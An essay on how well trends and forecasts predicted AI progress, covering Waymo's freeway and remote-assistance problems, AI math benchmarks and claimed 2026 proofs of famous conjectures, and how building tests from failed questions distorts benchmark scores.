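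Roadworks were a problem again in 2026, this time at higher speed. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following June, it recalled almost its whole fleet to fix its software after cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had driven past signs saying the ramp was closed. The cars had encountered roadworks on city streets for years, but they encountered them on freeways only once they were good enough to drive there.

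Remote assistance was hardly a problem while every car had a safety driver. Now, when a driverless car can't determine what to do, it can stop and request help from staff in a distant office. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 161,824 such stops in California between July and September 2026, or one every 206 miles, a rate that had not improved since the previous quarter. Most of these stops are presumably harmless, but Waymo has to employ people to respond to them. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymos requested confirmation at once that some blocked junctions while they waited.

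Driverless cars are still largely untested in winter weather. None of the cities in Waymo's crash statistics gets much snow. Denver does, but Waymo opened there only in September 2026.

### Services in late 2026

Waymo is the most established operator in the United States. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the addition of Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought its service to 14 cities. In October, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported expansions in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. Waymo still has to prepare for new places. In Germany, it would start by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (Digital Journal, 2026).

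The safety results are good. The table shows crashes per million miles. The first three rows are from Waymo and the last is from the IIHS.

| Crashes | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious enough for a police report | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

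The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, and that gap is too large to be chance. Waymo used human crash data from the same counties and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. However, the comparison leaves out freeways, so it doesn't cover the roads involved in the June recall. It also doesn't adjust for time of day.

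The human average also includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Attentive, sober drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. TechSpot notes that the IIHS also found that a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' happened in the dark, even though Waymo's laser and radar sensors don't need light. The IIHS also found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly above the human rate while the company was still testing there.

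Waymo's growth has been fast but has slowed. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and extended the trend to a million a week by early 2026. This projection was consistent with the trend, since rides had doubled about every five months and needed two more doublings. But Waymo did not reach that number. In September 2026, its best month in California, it gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state, only 50% more than a year earlier.

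The national total has to be estimated. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates that at least 2,100 of Waymo's roughly 3,600 cars were in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, Waymo gave about 600,000 rides a week nationwide. The headline's four million rides a month, which Herger poses as a question, would be about 920,000 a week. Both figures are below a million a week, more than half a year after the predicted date.

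Part of the shortfall came from the long tail. Waymo halted freeway rides for more than two months over the construction zones, and Hubbard found that rides in California dipped during the pause. The trend in rides could not have reflected this problem, because Waymo had barely used freeways while the trend was forming. Demand may be another limit. Driverless cars in California drove 18% more miles between July and September than in the previous quarter but gave 3% fewer rides, and they had no passenger for nearly half of their miles.

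### Whether software has the same long tail

Driverless cars support the claim that solving the main obstacle reveals many smaller ones. Lane keeping and object detection worked well enough for public demonstrations by 2012, but the smaller problems took most of the following decade. But the claim doesn't imply that the smaller problems never run out. *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023) described self-driving cars as still not ready for prime time after 16 years. Since then, Waymo's total driverless mileage has grown from a few million miles to more than 270 million, with far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. New problems kept appearing, but they no longer stopped the service from running.

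The essay compares the process to debugging, in which a programmer who seems one fix away from finishing keeps finding another bug. Ordinary software also has a long tail of problems, and the main difference is how long each one takes to find and fix. If 1,000 problems appear one after another and each takes an hour, the work takes six weeks. At a week each, it takes 19 years. Installing a repair is quick in both cases, since Waymo also updates its cars by software. Finding rare failures and confirming that repairs work takes much longer on the road than on a test computer, where a program can run a million times overnight and a crash hurts nobody.

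Software can also tolerate a much higher failure rate when someone can check the result. If an AI system writes a correct program half the time and automatic tests catch every wrong one, it needs two attempts on average, and the user may never see the failure. A car can't undo a mistake at a junction and try again. A forecaster who required a failure rate of one in a million for software that can be checked would predict far too late a date.

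That argument fails when nobody notices the error or nobody can undo it. A program may pass all its tests and still leak customers' passwords, and an AI agent that deletes a company's only copy of its records can't fix the mistake by trying again. Software errors can also spread faster than the harm from a car crash. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many before anyone could withdraw it. Work with such risks needs a success rate closer to a driverless car's, so a trend based on tasks that AI completes half the time will make AI seem closer to doing this work than it is. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can work alone for far less time at an 80% success rate than at 50%.

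## Mathematics, from school problems to famous conjectures

Driverless cars took years longer than most forecasters expected, but AI systems passed one mathematics test after another ahead of the predicted dates. In 2026 they solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for generations.

### A forecasting contest with four benchmarks

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers behind the unpublished 2016 list, commissioned a forecasting contest. On the platform Hypermind, 60 to 70 forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave probability distributions instead of single numbers, so Steinhardt could check whether the true score fell within the range they thought likely. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four years.

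Steinhardt had helped create one of the benchmarks, MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The table compares the forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
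| Something Something v2 (actions in short videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (pictures altered to fool a network) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters expected the MMLU score to rise 13 points from its 2021 level of 44%, but it rose more than 23. On MATH, the best system had scored 6.9% when the contest began, and they expected scores to reach 52% in June 2025, a forecast Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. The best score came within two points of 52% three years before that date.

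The forecast for MATH missed by so much partly by chance. Minerva, a Google language model trained on a large amount of mathematical text, scored 50.3%, and Google published the result on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecast of 21% for the next date, June 2023, was also far too low. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, puts the best score by then at 69.6%.

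Low pay might explain some of the errors, since the prizes for each benchmark came to about $80 per participant. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Neither problem affected Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters whom Steinhardt paid separately to predict the MATH score for 2026. They gave it only about a one in four chance of being above 50%.

### Why the early scores looked flat

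The trend available in 2021 gave little reason to expect a jump. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) tested language models of different sizes. The smallest, with 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), scored 5.4%, and a version 15 times larger scored 6.9%. That is a gain of about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, to about 10^35 parameters. GPT-3, the largest model tested, had fewer than 10^12.

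They concluded that larger models alone would not solve MATH and that the field would probably need new algorithms. Thompson and colleagues reasoned similarly about ImageNet. In both cases, extrapolation gave an estimate of what the existing method would require, but not of how soon someone would find a better one. Researchers found a better method for MATH in about a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier found that models became less accurate when they wrote out a solution step by step before answering. Minerva's better method also included writing out the steps, along with generating many solutions to each problem and choosing the most common answer. Writing out the steps became useful once models were good enough at each one.

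An invented example shows why scores can stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, any mistake ruins the answer, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 75% of the time solves 6% of such problems. At 93% per step it solves 48%, and at 99% it solves 90%. A forecaster who sees only final answers would underestimate how much mathematics the first model has already learned.

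Forecasters who refit a straight line after a jump in scores can make the opposite error and predict too much progress. MATH scores rose by 43 points between August 2021 and June 2022. Another year at that pace would have brought them to about 98%, but systems reached only 69.6%. Steinhardt did better by adding up the likely effects of particular improvements, such as larger models and more mathematical training text. The true score for 2023 fell at the 41st percentile of his July 2022 forecast, close to the middle. The total was more accurate than the reasoning behind it, because Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data.

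Other forecasters adjusted more slowly. In a 2022 tournament, people with strong records in general forecasting at first gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Hypermind's forecasters gave a reasonable range for MATH in 2023 but were wrong about MMLU again. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, but OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

For a human comparison, six university students each spent an hour on 20 MATH problems without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 40% right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Minerva overtook the lowest-scoring student in 2022, and the next generation of tests had to be much harder.

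### FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched the FrontierMath test in November 2024. It contains hundreds of original problems by professional mathematicians, nearly all of them unpublished so that models can't learn the answers in training. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. The model may run Python code, and it submits a short program that returns the answer, which a computer can mark.

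The best models solved about 2% of the problems at launch. In December, OpenAI reported 25% for o3, an early reasoning model. OpenAI ran that evaluation itself and may have used more computing power, better software around the model or a different selection of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 38% in Epoch AI's own test.

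A straight line through that first year's scores rises 36 percentage points a year. It gives 50% for March 2026, which is what GPT-5.4 Pro scored at about that time, and 100% for the summer of 2027. People also forecast accurately. The median forecast for the end of 2025 in an AI Digest survey was 40%, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the result as 40.7%.

The trend line failed to predict results on the hardest part of the test, Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that Epoch AI added in July 2025. Epoch AI kept all but two of the problems private.

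| Date | Model | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (revised version) |

Between July 2025 and March 2026, the score rose about four points a month. At that pace, it would have reached 63% in September 2026 and Astra's score in May 2027. Traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* made a similar estimate. At one point, their odds made 60 to 70% the most likely range for the end of 2026, with a 4% chance of 90% or more.

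Some of the final jump came from fixes to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven. If the old version would have marked a correct answer to any of those 19 as wrong, GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers came from only about 30 sound problems, and its score would be nearer 60% than 38%. Some of the faults were presumably milder, so the true figure probably lies in between. Errors in the answer key distorted the trend, as they did with ImageNet, but here they made the models look worse than they were.

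OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see part of it, which may give its models an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* tested for this by comparing GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI has and the 20 it doesn't. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of the others. The difference isn't statistically significant, but memorised answers would produce the opposite pattern.

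Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the revised Tier 4, a score that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. The 40 included the last problem that no AI had solved before, as henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. This result saturated the test 14 months after its launch.

### Training on answers that a computer can check

Most of this acceleration came from a change in how developers train models. Mathematics problems with known answers are verifiable tasks, meaning that a computer can check the result quickly. Developers can have a model try a problem many times and use a program to compare each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to read the attempts, so developers can train the model on millions of them.

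OpenAI used a simple version of this to set the 2023 record on MATH. Its researchers had GPT-4 write solutions to practice problems, kept those with the correct final answer, and trained the model on them, intending only to teach it a tidy format. Steinhardt suspects this step also improved accuracy, because a similar technique had raised another model's score on school word problems from 74% to 82%.

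Reasoning models apply the idea on a much larger scale through reinforcement learning, which trains them to detect mistakes and try another approach. A trend line from before 2024 could not include this improvement because it was based on models that had mostly learned by imitating text.

Mathematics suited the method unusually well. A wrong answer does no harm, whereas a driverless car can't practise rare accidents on public roads. The MATH benchmark also came with 7,500 practice problems and a marking program, which provided some of the material needed to train models to do well on it. Models trained this way have improved less at work that no program can mark.

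Running a model more often would not have been enough. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted the problems that models had solved in at least one of many attempts. GPT-5 solved 46% at least once in 32 runs, but only one of those was a problem that no other model or run had solved. The title's 70% was a fair estimate for the models of 2025 but would have been a poor forecast for those of 2026, because they had new training as well as more attempts.

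A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, which matters more in research, where the goal is a proof. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, every step of a proof follows from definitions and earlier results by fixed rules, so a small program can check the whole proof. Writing a proof in Lean is therefore also a verifiable task, even when nobody knows beforehand whether the statement is true.

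### The dates researchers gave for famous problems

AI researchers had expected machines to need decades for this kind of work. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was that AI would take about 43 years to routinely prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. By the 2023 round, the estimate had fallen to 22 years, or 2045. Researchers in that round estimated 27 years, or 2050, for solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

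AI also succeeded in school competitions sooner than forecast. In July 2022, soon after Minerva was announced, forecasters on the platform Metaculus expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about seven years. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores after three years.

AI then solved three famous research problems within about six months. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946, Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a set of a given size in the plane. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model showed that it can grow substantially faster.

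In September, OpenAI solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem was whether a smooth flow can break down and reach infinite speed, and OpenAI proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution that needs no outside force. An even larger announcement on the same day overshadowed theirs, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

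Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, gives the background to the claim that Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the irregular distribution of the prime numbers to what is now called the zeta function. The hypothesis is that every zero of this function, apart from those at the negative even numbers, has a real part of one half. If this is true, the primes stay about as close as possible to their predicted density.

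Whether these results meet the survey's milestones depends partly on how much human help is allowed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. A strict reader might therefore credit the proof to a person with a very capable assistant. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is closer to what the survey asked about. Even if only that result counts, the milestone was met 24 years before the median date.

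The milestone for journal papers is harder to score, because the survey required AI to produce such theorems routinely and to choose which ones to prove. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* revisited a looser forecast, made in January 2026, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Its author first judged that the forecast had clearly failed, but found the case more ambiguous on closer inspection. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected AI to prove ordinary journal theorems five years before it solved a famous problem, but in 2026 it solved a famous problem while people were still arguing about whether it had reached the milestone for ordinary theorems.

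### The problems AI did not solve

A list of solved problems leaves out the failures, so it can make AI look far more reliable than it is. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on more than 370 mathematics problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them, a rate that readers could not have calculated from the manuscripts alone.

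The same bias affects estimates of cost. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five models on 68 open problems posed by Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their importance and difficulty. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none.

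With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra's total rose to five significant open problems. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each problem solved.

These attempts also show that some problems were much easier for Astra than others. It succeeded in 14 of about 192 attempts, or 7%. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, while 172 attempts on 63 others all failed. If every problem had been equally hard for it, the chance of solving a particular one six times in six would have been less than one in a million. A model quickly solves what it can and then gets stuck until a better model or method arrives, so a forecaster who assumed the same chance of success for every open problem would wrongly expect repeated attempts to clear the list steadily.

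Before the results were in, it was hard to tell which problems AI could solve, and fame was a poor guide. The Riemann hypothesis, probably the best-known problem in mathematics, was solved after resisting proof for more than 160 years, while Astra failed to solve most of Bloom's 68 problems, which few people outside their field have heard of. The comparison is unfair because Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through the Riemann hypothesis, whereas all of Astra's attempts on a problem cost about $3,200 on average. Companies have more reason to spend heavily on famous problems, so fame may have made an early solution more likely by attracting effort, even if it also reflected real difficulty.

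Long-standing problems may also be hard for people for reasons that matter less to AI. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's observation that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people could master all of that. Written versions of the proof exceeded 250,000 pages, which nobody could comfortably write. Reading one at 20 pages a day would take 34 years.

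### Checking, sorting and choosing

Once AI could produce many proofs, mathematicians had to work out which were right. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this problem a "trust bottleneck". No researcher can verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they trust. A model has no such reputation, and it can write a convincing proof that contains a mistake. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

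Lean removes much of this difficulty. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, and the volunteers who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they checked:

- that the formal statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it
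- that the code compiles without errors, which dozens of people confirmed
- that the code proves this statement and not a slightly different one
- that several independent checking programs accept every step

Two of the checking programs come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. The volunteers ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof, so hidden malicious code could not interfere.

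A computer cannot settle the first of the four on its own. It can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement matches the original problem. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already written and examined a formal statement in Mathlib. Less famous problems often have no such statement. Epoch AI had to use AI to write 18 of the 68 formal statements in its Erdős test, and warned that those 18 might contain errors.

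Translating a proof into Lean can also take far more work than finding it. OpenAI's argument about unit distances was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument used a deep earlier theorem that nobody had added to the library. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with computer-checkable proofs, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). People have to check the rest themselves or translate them.

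AI can speed up that reading too. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without Lean. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within hours. Finding an error in a long proof by hand could once have taken months.

Mathematicians use proofs to learn why something is true and to get ideas for other problems, and even a correct proof may not help them do either. The Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis came with no human-readable paper. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Torres cites, expects extracting its ideas to take years.

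Mathematicians also have to decide which results deserve attention. In *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*, a post from August 2026, the financier Alexander Gerko observes that there were already too few mathematicians to process the AI-assisted results coming out. The strain is visible across the sciences. Monthly submissions to arXiv, where researchers share papers before peer review, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. Its moderators complained of "thin papers of narrow scope", and from 1 October it limited each person to two submissions a month, as it explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Such a limit does little to reduce the total when more people are submitting, and October still set a record of 42,152, according to Times Higher Education.

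Choosing problems has become more important for the same reason. Bloom's catalogue contains 1,217 Erdős problems, of which 652 were unsolved when Epoch AI announced its test. Many had never attracted much interest and turned out to be easy with modest effort. A count of solved problems gives those the same weight as questions central to a whole field. Bloom selected 68 problems using his own judgement of what mattered, which no program can check the way it checks an answer or a proof. Epoch AI openly calls the selection subjective.

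Other sciences have a similar bottleneck in testing. AI can suggest an experiment in seconds, but someone still has to grow the cells or build the apparatus. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk.

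These later stages limit how much faster problem-solving can speed up research. Suppose a project takes ten months, five to find a result and five to check, explain and publish it. If AI makes finding the result ten times faster, the project still takes five and a half months, so research moves about 1.8 times as fast. A forecaster who extended the trend in solved problems would expect a speedup closer to tenfold.

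## New tests built from questions that models fail

When models saturate a benchmark, as they did with MATH and FrontierMath, researchers need a harder one. Many build it by collecting questions, running current models on them and keeping the ones the models get wrong. This reliably produces low scores, however capable the models are. A forecaster who starts a trend line from those scores needs to know how the researchers chose the questions.

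### Humanity's Last Exam

By early 2025, the best language models scored over 90% on MMLU, one of the tests in Steinhardt's forecasting contest. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder exam of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. One question is about how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another is about the pronunciation of a psalm in Biblical Hebrew. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, with prizes of up to $5,000 each.

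Question writers had to test each question on several leading models before submitting it. Every model had to fail if the question had an exact answer, but one could succeed if it was multiple-choice, to allow for a lucky guess. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter, and expert reviewers and the organisers chose the final questions from those.

The organisers then tested eight models on the finished exam, including four that they had used as filters.

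| Model | Used as a filter | Score at launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

Phan and colleagues write that the low scores are "partially by design". They say the models used to reject questions got a few right by chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. But Grok 2 also did badly, although nobody had used it to reject questions, so the exam was hard for models of that period generally. Comparing o1 with o3-mini is less fair, because only o1 had been used to reject questions.

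As with the hardest ImageNet pictures, the filter also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of them passed the filter, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 16%. Reviewers removed some faulty questions, but in a later audit experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the public answers. If all of those answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%.

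Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI listed scores of 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both with tools. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, lists 55.5% for the earlier Claude Fable 5 in *All evaluations*.

### How selection changes a score

Building a test from questions a model failed can make the model appear to improve later, even if its ability hasn't changed. Suppose a model always answers 8,000 of 10,000 questions correctly and gets each of the other 2,000 right half the time. It scores about 90%. Researchers run it once and build a new test from the roughly 1,000 questions it fails, so its initial score on the new test is 0%. If they run the same model again, it will get about 500 of those questions right and score about 50%.

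Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Some of the failures were bad luck, and the bad luck doesn't repeat. If the second run came from a new model with the same ability, released six months later, a forecaster would see a rise of 50 points and predict a perfect score within another six months.

The size of the jump depends on why the model failed. In each row below, the model scores 90% on the original 10,000 questions and fails 1,000 of them.

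| Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong | Score on the new test, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 8,500 | 1,000 | 500 | 25% |
| 9,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |

A second run therefore shows how much of the apparent difficulty was luck. Researchers can also filter more strictly by keeping just the questions that the model in the middle row fails on three consecutive runs. About 625 questions remain, and the model scores only 10% on them in another run.

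The four models used to filter questions for Humanity's Last Exam scored between 2.7% and 8.0% when they took it again, so most of their original failures were not bad luck. Regression to the mean can explain only a few points of the later rise to 65%. But selecting questions that models failed did determine the starting score. The organisers could have made it 30% with the same models by accepting some easier questions.

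Selection also affects a second result from the exam. Each model had to state its confidence in every answer, and its calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, was above 70 percentage points for all eight models. Phan and colleagues conclude that models fail to recognise when a question is beyond them, but a test built from failures can't show how overconfident models are on ordinary questions. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence and gets nine in ten right is perfectly calibrated, yet on a test made only of its mistakes it would be 90% confident and 0% accurate.

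### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Researchers can also select a whole kind of task that models do badly. François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure what ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. ARC Prize adds a new version as models improve.

The first version of ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles in which the system sees a few examples of a rule and has to apply it to a new case. By September 2026, the five models that had scores in OpenAI's comparison were all between 97.5% and 98.5%, so the test no longer separated them. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the basic format but made the puzzles more complex (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games that have no instructions.

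| Test | Published | Early best score | Best score in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 13.4% (launch) | 65.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 37.6% (commercial models, December 2025) | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (launch) | 99.9%, or 62.7% with standard software |

The December score for ARC-AGI-2 comes from ARC Prize (2025), and the launch score for ARC-AGI-3 comes from Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Smaller systems improved quickly too. In ARC Prize's yearly competition for programs that work offline on limited computing power, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

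ARC Prize set the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it had not chosen for puzzle skill, and people can solve all the games. The low scores at launch therefore did not come from question-by-question filtering. Models really were far behind people at this kind of task in March 2026, but the gap lasted less than six months.

ARC Prize had also expected that models able to solve the games would still need many more actions than people, because they would explore less efficiently. Instead, a leading model tended either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. On average, Astra used 52% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. The test's designers knew its tasks better than any outside forecaster, but they too underestimated how completely the gap would close.

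### Easy questions with uneven results

Some new tests use questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google researchers published in November 2026. One of its 544 questions shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

The authors wrote original questions and tried each one four times on five models. A question qualified if any model got it wrong even once, which is a much weaker filter than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. A question that every model answers correctly 97% of the time would still have a 46% chance of qualifying. The authors then kept the questions that at least three of four people solved, checked them for ambiguity and added three close variants of each, producing 136 families of four questions.

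On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The five models averaged 86%.

Small error rates add up over 16 tries. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on one try. If its mistakes fell at random, it would get through only 70% of families without a mistake (0.978¹⁶). It got through 92.4%, because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from such consistent failures. The other half came from questions that a model sometimes got right, and only this half resembles the bad luck in the invented example.

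About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. More thinking time raised the consistency score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

"Easy for people" needs qualification. The people in the study worked without calculators or other aids, and they answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' scores. Human accuracy was 80.3% before the researchers removed questions that too few people solved. Nobody measured whether people would be consistent over 16 tries.

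### Three reasons why hard problems keep appearing

When AI passes one set of tests, researchers soon publish another on which it does badly. One reason is that they look for questions that models fail. Even if models had very few weaknesses, a thorough search would find enough questions for a new test. The existence of a hard benchmark is therefore poor evidence of how many weaknesses remain.

Another reason is the "AI effect", the tendency to stop regarding a task as evidence of intelligence once a machine can do it. Many people saw skill at chess as evidence of intelligence until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and afterwards described the machine as just a fast calculator. If people redefine intelligence this way whenever AI advances, no trend line will ever reach it.

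Changing one's mind about a task can also be reasonable. People valued chess as a test because they assumed that anything good at chess would be good at much else, and Deep Blue showed that this was false. One way to tell whether an objection is reasonable or just moves the goal after a model succeeds is to check whether people raised it before the result. Phan and colleagues wrote at launch that a high score on their exam would not alone suggest AGI, and ARC Prize said the same about ARC-AGI-3 when it released the test.

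AI abilities also develop unevenly. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed what is now called Moravec's paradox: computers could match adults at intelligence tests and board games more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so the skills that people find effortless may be the hardest to engineer.

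The results of Kelly and colleagues fit this pattern. People did best on visual questions (84%) and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones (76%), while the models scored 83% on the visual questions and 98% on the others. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so categories that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. The search for failures may have strengthened the pattern. A logic question that a model gets wrong probably has to be intricate enough to confuse people too, whereas a picture of overlapping keys may be enough to make a model miscount.

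The paradox doesn't apply to all visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tests judgements about distance and position. GPT-6 Astra was right 94% of the time about which objects were closer or further left, compared with 87% for people. On whether objects were within a given distance, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 71% for people. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.

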